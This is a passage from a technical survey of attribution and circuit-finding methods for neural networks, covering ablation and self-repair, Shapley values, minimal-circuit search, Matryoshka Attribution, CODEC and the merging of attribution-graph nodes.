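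Some self-repair involves no neurons at all, because the normalization step before the output scales up whatever remains when a removal shrinks the residual stream's spread. If the spread was $S$ before the ablation and is $S'$ afterwards, a head whose removal affects nothing else changes the answer's score by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

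With a score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the spread hides 38% of the head's direct effect. By a rough estimate, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest keeping the spread fixed during ablation, or at least not setting activations to zero, because that changes the spread most.

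McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates when that layer is ablated. The answer depends on why one is asking. The first layer explains why the model said "baseball", because the second layer's extra contribution never occurred in the intact network. Someone who wants to stop the model from saying "baseball" has to deal with both layers.

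Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic that ablation can still find circuits, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top of the ranking even if ablation considerably understates their effects. This is more reassuring for averages over many prompts than for a single prompt, where self-repair can completely hide a head's effect.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with backups by testing each neuron in many different contexts. Start with every neuron off and switch them on one at a time in a random order. Credit each neuron with the change in the output when it comes on, and average its credit over all possible orders. For $n$ neurons, this gives

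$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, and $V(S)$ is the output when only the neurons in $S$ are on. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so every size gets equal weight.

In the backup network, whichever neuron is turned on first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each neuron comes first in half of the orderings, so both have a Shapley value of ½. In the joint network, whichever neuron is turned on second gets the credit, so the values are again ½ and ½. In both networks, the Shapley values add up to the output, unlike the ablation scores.

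| Network | Cost of removing one neuron | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, max(a, b) | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Joint, a × b | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Sum, (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

But the Shapley values are the same in all three networks, so they don't show how the neurons work together. It helps to also report how much the output drops when each neuron is removed on its own. With two neurons, a drop smaller than the Shapley value indicates that one neuron acts as a backup for the other, and a larger drop indicates that the neurons depend on each other.

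The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the output that satisfies four requirements. The values must add up to the total, a neuron that never changes the output must get zero, and two interchangeable neurons must get the same value. If the output is the sum of two measures, each neuron's value must be the sum of its values for those measures. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires $V$ for every subset of the $n$ neurons, which means $2^n$ evaluations, or about $10^{159}$ for the 528 channels of mixed4d.

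Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values for Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, by sampling. They measured a filter's contribution to the network's accuracy over many photographs, not to a single output. Their procedure shuffles the filters, removes them one by one and records each drop in accuracy. Removing a filter means fixing its output at its average. They saved computation in two ways:

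- Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the procedure stops and gives the remaining filters zero for that round. This made it almost ten times faster.
- The procedure tracks the uncertainty of each estimate and keeps sampling only those filters that might or might not belong to the top 100. In a smaller network, this cut the number of samples per filter from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

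Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing twenty lowered it to 8%, and removing thirty left the network effectively unable to classify. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

Despite its name, the method scores 17,216 whole filters, so the experiment, like the 2018 ones with conductance, doesn't show which positions mattered. The comparison with random filters also doesn't show that interactions were important, because ranking filters by the effect of removing each one alone would beat random filters too. The experiment does show that sampling makes Shapley values practical for thousands of units if one only needs to know which values are largest.

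### Grouping before or after scoring

One can score a channel or a head by adding up its neurons' Shapley values, as with any other scores, or by treating the whole group as a single unit from the start and switching all its neurons on and off together. The two methods can give different scores.

Suppose the output is 1 only if neurons a, b and c are all on. If they are switched on in a random order, the last one gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values of a and b add up to 2/3. If a and b are treated as one unit, the pair and c each come last half the time, so each gets 1/2. Grouping a and b has raised the value of c from 1/3 to 1/2, although c itself hasn't changed.

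Grouping neurons before scoring them can also raise a group's score. If c alone is enough for the output, and so are a and b together, then scoring the neurons separately gives 2/3 to c and 1/6 each to a and b, for a sum of 1/3. If a and b are scored as a single unit, the pair gets 1/2, because either the pair or c is enough on its own.

The grouping of the other neurons matters as well. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018), in *The Shapley Group Value*, merge one group and leave everyone else separate. If the output needs all $n$ units, a merged group of $c$ units gets $1/(n - c + 1)$. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, instead divide all the units into groups and compare group with group. For a layer of 100 neurons that are all necessary, a group of 60 could get any of these scores:

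| Procedure | Score of the 60 neurons |
|---|---|
| Add their separate Shapley values | 0.6 |
| Merge the 60, leave the other 40 separate | 1/41, or about 0.02 |
| Merge the 60, merge the other 40 | 0.5 |

Jullum and colleagues prove that adding up the neurons' scores afterwards gives the same result as grouping the neurons first if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. When removed neurons take fixed replacement values, the first condition is enough, and even that is stricter than necessary because both procedures split an interaction between two neurons equally. The results can then differ only if three or more neurons interact, as in the example with a, b and c.

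Grouping neurons first also takes much less computation. Going from 50 neurons to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in each Shapley value by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. A layer split into ten groups takes 1,024 evaluations, however many neurons it has.

With integrated gradients, the order makes no difference. When a, b and c all rise together from 0 to 1, each gets

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

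so the pair gets 2/3 whether one thinks of it as two neurons or as one unit. The score of a group is by definition the sum of its members' scores, and the same goes for conductance.

Integrated gradients and grouped Shapley values also share an advantage over added Shapley values. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. A lender can record late payments as two counts, under and over three months late, or as the total and the count over three months. Both versions contain the same information, and the model can be rewritten to give identical predictions. In their example, the borrower has 40 payments over three months late and none under. The group's score, out of a change in output of almost exactly 1, is then:

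| Procedure | Under and over three months | Total and over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separate Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Score the group as one unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add the integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sum of the Shapley values changes because the second version has two large numbers, either of which is enough to trigger a prediction of default. This is a strong reason not to add separate Shapley values for a group of coordinates in the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary.

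The right score depends on the purpose. Removing both a and b shows what would happen without them, and in the three-neuron example this eliminates the whole output. The sum of 2/3 suits a comparison in which every neuron counts equally and groups only organize the results. Its advantage is that regrouping never changes the total for a given set of neurons. The score of ½ suits groups that are kept or removed as a unit, such as an attention head among other heads. An author who reports this score should also say how the remaining neurons were grouped.

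Flores and colleagues point out that the best individual neurons don't always form the best group, which matters when choosing a small set to keep. Suppose the output is 3 × max(a, b) + c, and each neuron is 1 if kept and 0 if removed. The Shapley values of a, b and c are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Keeping a and b, the two with the highest values, gives an output of 3, while keeping a and c gives 4.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

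Finding a circuit doesn't require dividing credit among neurons, only identifying a set of them that is sufficient. But finding the smallest such set is hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for classifiers with ReLU activation functions, finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is NP-complete when all other inputs take fixed baseline values. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, although checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy. The problem is even harder if the set has to be sufficient whatever values the other inputs take. The theorem is about inputs, but the same difficulty applies to a hidden layer's neurons, because they are the inputs of the layers after it.

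Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove a stronger result in neuroscience. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, they show that finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. Approximating the smallest size, even roughly, is also PSPACE-hard. But their proof depends on loops, through which a neuron's state can affect its own later state. In a circuit with loops, even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-hard. GoogLeNet has no loops, and neither does a transformer while it computes a single token, so one forward pass is enough to determine whether the output neuron fires. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the circuits discussed here.

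The NP-completeness result applies, but it concerns the worst case. Some trained networks may be much easier cases, especially if few of their neurons interact. Researchers should still describe a circuit as the smallest they found, unless they have proved that no smaller one exists. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for circuits in simulations based on the wiring of animal nervous systems, does this. It also warns that sufficient circuits are generally not unique, so a search shouldn't be judged mainly by its overlap with one reference circuit. Oskin's repeated searches showed the same problem in language models, often returning different sets of units.

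### A circuit search with guarantees

Researchers can prove more about small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest. In the table, a circuit is valid if it matches the full network closely enough, and $n$ is the number of units.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
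| Quasi-minimal | At least one unit is indispensable | About log $n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks the circuit | Up to about $n^2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of units breaks the circuit | About $n$, under a condition |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller valid circuit exists | Exponential in the worst case |

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary neurons, because neurons can interact. Suppose a circuit has one neuron that supplies the right output, another that adds 5 and a third that subtracts 5. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing the last two together does not. Hadad and colleagues give a similar example with a logic circuit. Subset-minimality rules this out, but a subset-minimal circuit may still not be the smallest. In the network where either c or the pair a and b is enough, the pair is subset-minimal even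 though c alone is enough.

The simplest search goes through the units once and drops each one that the circuit can do without. It finds a subset-minimal circuit provided that adding units never breaks a valid circuit. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this, because adding a neuron with an opposing effect can stop the circuit from matching the network. Hadad and colleagues guarantee it by requiring a valid circuit to match the network for every input in a continuous range, and for every replacement value that the removed units could have on inputs from a range at least as wide. Their guarantee also needs a technical assumption about the network's activations. Verification software checks the match by computing guaranteed bounds instead of testing samples.

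Blocking sets, which are sets of units whose removal breaks every circuit, can help find the smallest circuit. If an output needs c and at least one of a and b, then {c} and {a, b} are blocking sets. Every valid circuit must contain a unit from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit, here {a, c} or {b, c}. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest set containing a unit from each is still a lower limit on the circuit's size. In experiments that searched for blocking sets of up to three units, some circuits from the simple search matched this lower limit, which proves that they are as small as possible.

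They also tested how well ordinary circuits hold up when the input changes slightly. For each data set, they compared circuits checked on sample inputs with circuits verified over the whole range.

| Data set | Unit | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held over the range | Average size, verified | Seconds per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neuron | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 |
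| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Filter | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Filter | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | Filter | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 |

The verified circuits hold over the whole range by construction. Surprisingly, this took only a few more units. But even on these small networks, a search that took less than a second with samples took from minutes to most of an hour with verification. Current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models, so the guarantees aren't yet available for large language models.

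### One ordering for every circuit size

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking of units directly, without guarantees. It looks for one ordering in which the top 10, the top 100 or any other number of top units form a good circuit, so the circuits are nested like Russian dolls.

Every unit starts with a score of 0. Each training step then does the following:

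1. Pick a random circuit size $k$ and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn each score $s_i$ into a mask $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$.
3. Run the model and use the masks to mix each unit's value with its value on the second prompt, as in multi-granular node pruning.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust all scores by gradient descent to improve it.

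For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Each mask grows with $k$, so a unit never drops out as the circuit gets bigger.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. On average, the first step of plain gradient descent gives each unit its integrated-gradients score, weighted toward the middle of the path, minus the average over all units. Later steps, however, measure each unit's effect with the other units already masked according to their learned scores, so the score of a unit that is useful only in combination with another can rise once the other's score has risen.

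The scores rank neurons but don't divide credit among them. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every mask unchanged, so the total of the scores has no meaning and conservation doesn't apply. A backup neuron can also rank far down the list. In the network max(a, b), for example, b adds nothing once a is in the circuit. The ranking is therefore suited to finding a set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour, but not to finding every neuron one would have to remove to stop it.

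Requiring a single ordering can also rule out the best circuit at some sizes. Suppose c alone gives an output of 0.6, while a and b give 1 together but 0 separately. The best circuit of size one is {c} and the best of size two is {a, b}, so no single ordering can produce both. This seems to matter little in practice. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained masks with two older methods that search for each size separately, the resulting circuits were nearly nested.

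On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures faithfulness across many circuit sizes, Matryoshka Attribution took first place for circuits made of connections, with an average score of 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. On the public test set, it significantly outperformed every other method tested, both for connections and for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The poorly performing gradient methods ranked the heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked the MLP blocks differently.

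Arora, Acharya and colleagues then moved to finer units in Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks including subject-verb agreement and arithmetic. They scored each MLP neuron at each token, then neurons and heads together, and then learned features. Matryoshka Attribution had the best benchmark score for every kind of unit. On a second measure, which is higher for small circuits that still favor the right answer, it beat integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and came close behind for others. Choosing small values of $k$ more often put it ahead for those other units too, but lowered its benchmark score. The two older mask methods did worse overall, even with a separate mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation.

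Training needed more care at the level of neurons. With the usual settings, the updates made by the training algorithm Adam depend mostly on a gradient's sign and hardly on its size, so a setting was changed to preserve the size. The method also learns one ranking for a whole set of prompts, so, like any average over a dataset, it can hide rare effects.

### Searching for the interactions themselves

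Even a good ranking doesn't show which neurons depend on each other. Butler and colleagues search for these interactions with their algorithm SPEX. It ablates carefully chosen combinations of units, so that each measurement mixes the effects of many possible interactions, and then separates the effects with techniques from the theory of error-correcting codes. They assume that only a few interactions are influential and that each involves only a few units.

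An example with words instead of neurons shows the benefit of crediting groups. GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method based on Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors.

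A later version, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many ablations. It assumes that if a group of units has an important joint effect, smaller groups within it probably matter too. That assumption can fail, for example when the output is 1 only if exactly one of two neurons is on. Switching on the first neuron then raises the output when the second is off and lowers it when the second is on. Its average effect is zero, and so is the second neuron's, so their individual average effects don't show that the pair matters.

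Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads on a set of high-school history questions. Heads in early layers contributed mostly independently, so scoring each head separately described those layers better than later ones, where interactions mattered more. Most of the interactions in later layers were between heads in the same layer. Using the interactions to decide which heads to remove worked better than competing methods and could improve the model's answers.

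The methods now handle thousands of units, up from dozens. That is enough for all the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, but not for the 14,336 neurons in each of its MLP blocks at every token. A researcher who wants to measure interactions between neurons has to shorten the list first. Single ablations are a poor way to do this because they give backup neurons a score of zero. Integrated gradients with all neurons moving together would be safer. If the output is a + b, capped at 1, and both neurons equal 1, removing either one changes nothing. But as both rise together from 0 to 1, the output's slope with respect to each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron gets a score of ½ and stays on the list.

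## Forming groups from what neurons do together

Searching for interactions takes many ablations. Grouping neurons that are active together, or that contribute to the output together, takes less computation. These groups can include neurons from different channels, positions and layers, so a few of them may lose less information than a heatmap or a list of channels. But neurons in the same group don't necessarily interact, because two neurons can contribute together on every input even if their effects only add.

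### Factorizing a layer for one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed such groups in 2018 because totals lose too much information and there are too many single neurons to read. The first step is to flatten the block of activations into a table. For mixed4d, the table has 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns. Each cell is still one neuron.

The second step, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates this table $A$ with a small number of groups:

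$$A_{p,z} \approx \sum_g W_{p,g}\, H_{g,z} \qquad \text{with } W, H \geq 0$$

Each group $g$ has a weight $W$ for every position $p$ and a weight $H$ for every channel $z$. Multiplying the two gives the group's part of a neuron's activation. The algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimize the squared error.

Here is an invented table with three positions and four channels:

| | Floppy ear | Snout | Fur | Ball |
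|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neck | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Back | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly:

| | Weights for head, neck, back | Weights for ear, snout, fur, ball |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Group 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

For the fur neuron at the neck, group 1 gives 1 × 0 and group 2 gives 1 × 3, which add up to 3. A reader sees an ear-and-snout pattern on the head and neck, and a fur pattern on the neck and back. For mixed4d, six groups would replace 103,488 activations with 6 × 724 = 4,344 weights, and the reader would have six patterns to look at.

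Activations are never negative in a network with ReLU, so non-negative weights suit them. These weights also prevent groups from cancelling each other. According to the article, such groups reproduce the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones but seem more independent and meaningful, though this second judgment is an impression and was not measured.

The researcher chooses the number of groups, and with too few, different photographs can give the same result, as they did with totals. Two groups are enough to reproduce exactly either of the two dog photographs with equal totals from the first section. With only one group, a table with 2 in every cell fits both photographs as well as any other one-group table, so both can give that same table.

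### Activations, gradients or scores

The same procedure can factorize three different tables. Suppose the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" score is 1 for ear, 1 for snout, 0 for fur and 2 for ball at every position. Multiplying activations by gradients gives the attribution scores, and each table then has its own groups:

| Table | Groups | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Ear and snout on the head and neck; fur on the neck and back | What did the network detect? |
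| Gradients | Ear, snout and ball everywhere | What would change the output? |
| Attribution scores | Ear and snout on the head and neck | What produced this output? |

Fur is missing from the scores because the network detected it but didn't use it for this class. The photograph contains no ball, but the class score would rise if the ball channel became slightly active, so that channel appears only among the gradients.

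The article's demonstration factorized activations, so its groups describe what the network detected. One can still score such a group by multiplying its part of each activation by the gradient and adding the products, which gives 9 for the first group and 0 for the second. If the gradient is positive in one part of a group and negative in another, the products cancel, as they do within a channel.

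Factorizing the scores avoids this, but some scores can be negative, and non-negative weights can't reproduce those. A simple solution is to split the positive and negative scores into two tables and factorize each separately. This also separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Groups from different layers may not match, so the article also sketches a way to align an earlier layer's groups with a later layer's. The method splits each activation in the earlier layer among the later groups, in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, a fur activation of 6 with attributions of 4 to a "dog" group and −2 to a "rug" group becomes two entries, 4 and 2. The factorization then tends to put the same channel into different groups where it has different effects. The article presents this formulation as provisional.

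Each of these groups applies to only one photograph. The position weights in the example describe where this dog's head and back are. A photograph of a cyclist would make other channels active together, so someone who studies a thousand photographs gets a thousand unrelated sets of groups.

### Counting channels over a class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, objected that people tire of single-image explanations after a handful and have to find the common patterns themselves. Their system summarizes whole classes in GoogLeNet, using 1.2 million images:

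1. For each image, take every channel's largest activation over all positions.
2. Go down the list from the highest value and keep channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. For mixed4d, that is at most about 16 channels.
3. For each class, count the images in which each channel made the list.
4. Count the strongest connections between neighbouring layers in a similar way.
5. Run PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to pick out the channels that are both often active and well connected.

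They chose the maximum because it indicates how strongly a pattern appears, whereas a sum would also depend on how many places it appears in. The result for tench, a kind of fish, includes a channel for hands holding fish, which draws on channels for scales, fish and people. This is a plausible sign that the network learned from anglers' photographs.

Hohman and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends on this channel, but their method doesn't support this conclusion. They compute the counts from activations and connections between layers, without using the class score. The channel might be active in most tench photographs and still contribute little to the prediction.

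Counts over a class also don't show which channels occur together. If two channels are each on the list for half the images, they may always appear together or never appear together. To find out, one has to keep the images separate and look for groups in the table of images and channels.

### CODEC

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues do this with a method called CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (ICLR 2026). They applied it to ResNet-50 and 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to explain the highest raw class score. Their formula for hidden neurons is the same as the one for conductance. The calculation took 4.1 hours for 16 layers, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

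They then added up the contributions over positions, which left one number per channel and image. A sparse autoencoder approximates this table in much the same way as the 2018 factorization, but with images in place of positions:

$$c_{z,i} \approx \sum_m D_{z,m}\, L_{m,i} \qquad \text{with } D \geq 0$$

Here $c_{z,i}$ is the contribution of channel $z$ on image $i$. Each group $m$, called a mode, has a fixed weight $D$ for every channel and a loading $L$ for every image. Loadings below a threshold become zero, so only some modes are active on any one image. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels.

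On average over the layers, the modes reproduced 85% of the variance in the contributions. For comparison, Melander and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on activations, and its modes reproduced 84% of the variance in the activations. The two sets of modes fit their own data about equally well, so a poor fit in one set can't explain differences between them in later tests.

Melander and colleagues also measured how channels' positive and negative contributions are related, adding each sign separately over positions. In early layers, the two were highly correlated, meaning that channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. The correlation declined steadily with depth, so deeper channels were more likely to contribute mainly with one sign. One explanation they suggest is that neighbouring edges and textures are very similar, and early channels contribute with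 both signs to remove this redundancy, as some cells in the retina do.

This suggests that positive and negative contributions cancel more in the signed channel totals of early layers, but the correlation doesn't measure how much. Suppose three channels have positive and negative totals of 10 and −1, 20 and −2, and 30 and −3. The sizes of the positive and negative totals are perfectly correlated, but each channel's cancellation ratio is only 0.18. Reporting that ratio for each layer would measure the cancellation directly.

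#### Removing and keeping a mode's channels

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues chose, for each class, the mode whose loadings correlated best with it. They then removed either the channels with the highest weights in that mode or all the other channels. For the black widow spider, they used the two best modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. With only the selected channels, the network could still recognize black widows but few other classes.

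Across the 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen with contribution modes than with activation modes. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. Removing the late-layer channels from all the modes that correlated with dogs also eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs.

This is good evidence that contributions identify the relevant channels better than activations do. It is weaker evidence for grouping the channels into modes, because the main comparison was between two kinds of mode. A list of the channels with the highest average contribution for black widows might have worked as well. Grouping does get some support from the modes' loadings, which correlated better with classes than single channels did, even though the autoencoder was trained without class labels.

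Melander and colleagues compared runs with different random starts, after adding up all the modes in each run that correlated with a class. The sums were nearly identical, which shows that the combined pattern for "black widow" is stable, but the individual modes may not be. Larger dictionaries gave more modes per class without changing the sum much, so the number of modes is weak evidence of how many separate mechanisms the network has.

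#### What CODEC leaves out

CODEC sums each channel's contributions over all positions before it looks for groups, because the same grid cell shows different things in different photographs. Its modes can therefore recur across images, unlike the 2018 groups, but they don't include positions. The table doesn't show whether a floppy-ear channel's contribution came from the dog's ear or from the blanket, and no later step can assign the two cases to different modes.

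To restore some of this information, Melander and colleagues trace a mode's channels back to the pixels of each photograph. For one mode that correlates with violins, the resulting images show features such as shiny wood or hands, including in photographs from other classes. The tracing multiplies the input by a gradient, a simpler score than the one used to find the modes, because integrated gradients would take too much computation. These images help with interpreting a mode, but the modes still come from the channel totals.

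The modes also omit evidence against the predicted class, because the autoencoder receives only positive contributions. The paper describes two different orders for computing these. Its formulas add each channel's contributions over positions and then discard negative totals, so a channel with contributions of 6 and −5 enters as 1. For a later experiment, the paper describes separating positive from negative contributions before adding, and says that this follows the procedure for ResNet-50. In that order, the same channel would enter as 6.

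That later experiment used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Summing over tokens worked less well there, and removing a mode's channels had a weaker effect than in ResNet-50. Activation modes correlated better with classes than contribution modes did in two of the three kinds of layer examined, but removing the channels of contribution modes did more specific damage. In the deeper half of the model, removing the channels of activation modes from the running vectors hurt other classes more than the intended one. A group can therefore be a good indicator of a class without helping to produce the answer.

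CODEC can also generate hypotheses about biology. Melander and colleagues applied it to small networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. When several modes drove a cell at once, the visual pattern the cell responded to depended on the combination of modes. The hidden units of these networks resemble recorded cells, so researchers can use the modes to choose which real cells to test together.

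### Pruning attribution graphs

For language models, researchers often draw the units and their connections as an attribution graph, a name Hohman and colleagues also used for their graphs of channels. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. This transcoder covers all the MLP blocks at once, and its features can write to every later layer. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's errors.

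The graph treats attention weights and normalization as constants. Each feature's input is then a plain sum over its incoming connections, and the strength of a connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes between them. This makes the arithmetic exact for one prompt, but the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular token. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention weights.

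About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the usual settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes, and the graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to take in at once.

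Researchers therefore merge similar nodes into larger ones, usually called supernodes. In the diagram for "DAG", one merged node contains features for the word "Digital", and it leads to another whose features promote words that begin with D. Traditionally, the person reading the graph groups the nodes by hand, which takes one to two hours per graph.

### Merging by behaviour on other prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace this judgement with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five new prompts about the concepts in the original one, and the method records where each feature is most active. One feature in the graph for the Dallas question peaks on "is". On the new prompts it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules classify it as a feature that promotes the word "capital"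 rather than one that detects "is".

Features with the same role and the same name form a merged node. The result for the Dallas question differs considerably from an existing version that people made by hand:

| | By hand | By rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 of 1,182 |
| Merged nodes | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the nodes' input that comes from included features | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through them | 0.30 | 0.53 |

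The paper calls the third row "completeness", using the word in yet another sense. The rules include 22 times as many features, but almost half of the influence still does not pass through the eight boxes in the diagram.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, their groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin worked for 40 of 49 original states, and the handmade groups worked for 38. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to their meaning, worked for at most 6. This is strong evidence that the labels identify something the model uses. It also shows that a few well-chosen features can be almost as effective as a much longer list.

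The success rate varied with the subject:

| Swap | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures are the best results across several combinations of groups and several strengths, although the other two columns also come from a search over strengths. Random features often suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. Suppressing the original answer is therefore poor evidence that a group's label is correct. The rules' thresholds come from a few pilot graphs, and Birardi and Paulo didn't test how changing them affects the groups.

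### Clustering neurons by inputs and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without a transcoder. For each prompt, it measures how much each input token contributed to each neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five most likely next tokens. These measurements capture effects that may not show up in the texts that activate the neuron most. Beyond the first three layers, for example, the eight preceding tokens no longer explained a neuron's activation well.

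For each pair of neurons, ADAG measures how similar their input lists are ($u$) and how similar their output lists are ($v$), replaces negative similarities with zero, and combines the two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2uv}{u + v}$$

It averages the result over the prompts in which both neurons appear and then runs a standard clustering algorithm. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, with $u = 0.9$, but push the output in opposite directions, with $v = -0.8$. Their similarity is 0, so it does not lead the algorithm to put them in one group, where their effects would cancel. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a common clustering method. With 64 clusters, the figures were 0.0% and 10.3%.

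The clusters have no clear boundaries, though. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and a standard measure of separation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64. Values this low suggest that many neurons would fit just as well in a neighbouring cluster.

On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most of the 64 clusters to zero one at a time had little effect, but three had effects that matched their automatic labels:

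| Cluster set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The second cluster mixes the city and the state, which people had grouped separately in the earlier work on the same model. The third contributes negatively to the answer, so a method that keeps only positive contributions would have missed it.

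### Merging by description

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the simplest method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. It doesn't receive the features' layers and positions or the connections between them. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and a large one about 60 cents.

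On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. When Patel and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, a second model picked ten graphs for them to read, and they found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water.

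They also compared their groups with handmade ones. A judge read a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the handmade groups and 81 to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. But this test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from such descriptions. A person may also group features by their position or connections, which the judge doesn't see. On a test with texts instead of feature descriptions, the two kinds of group did about equally well.

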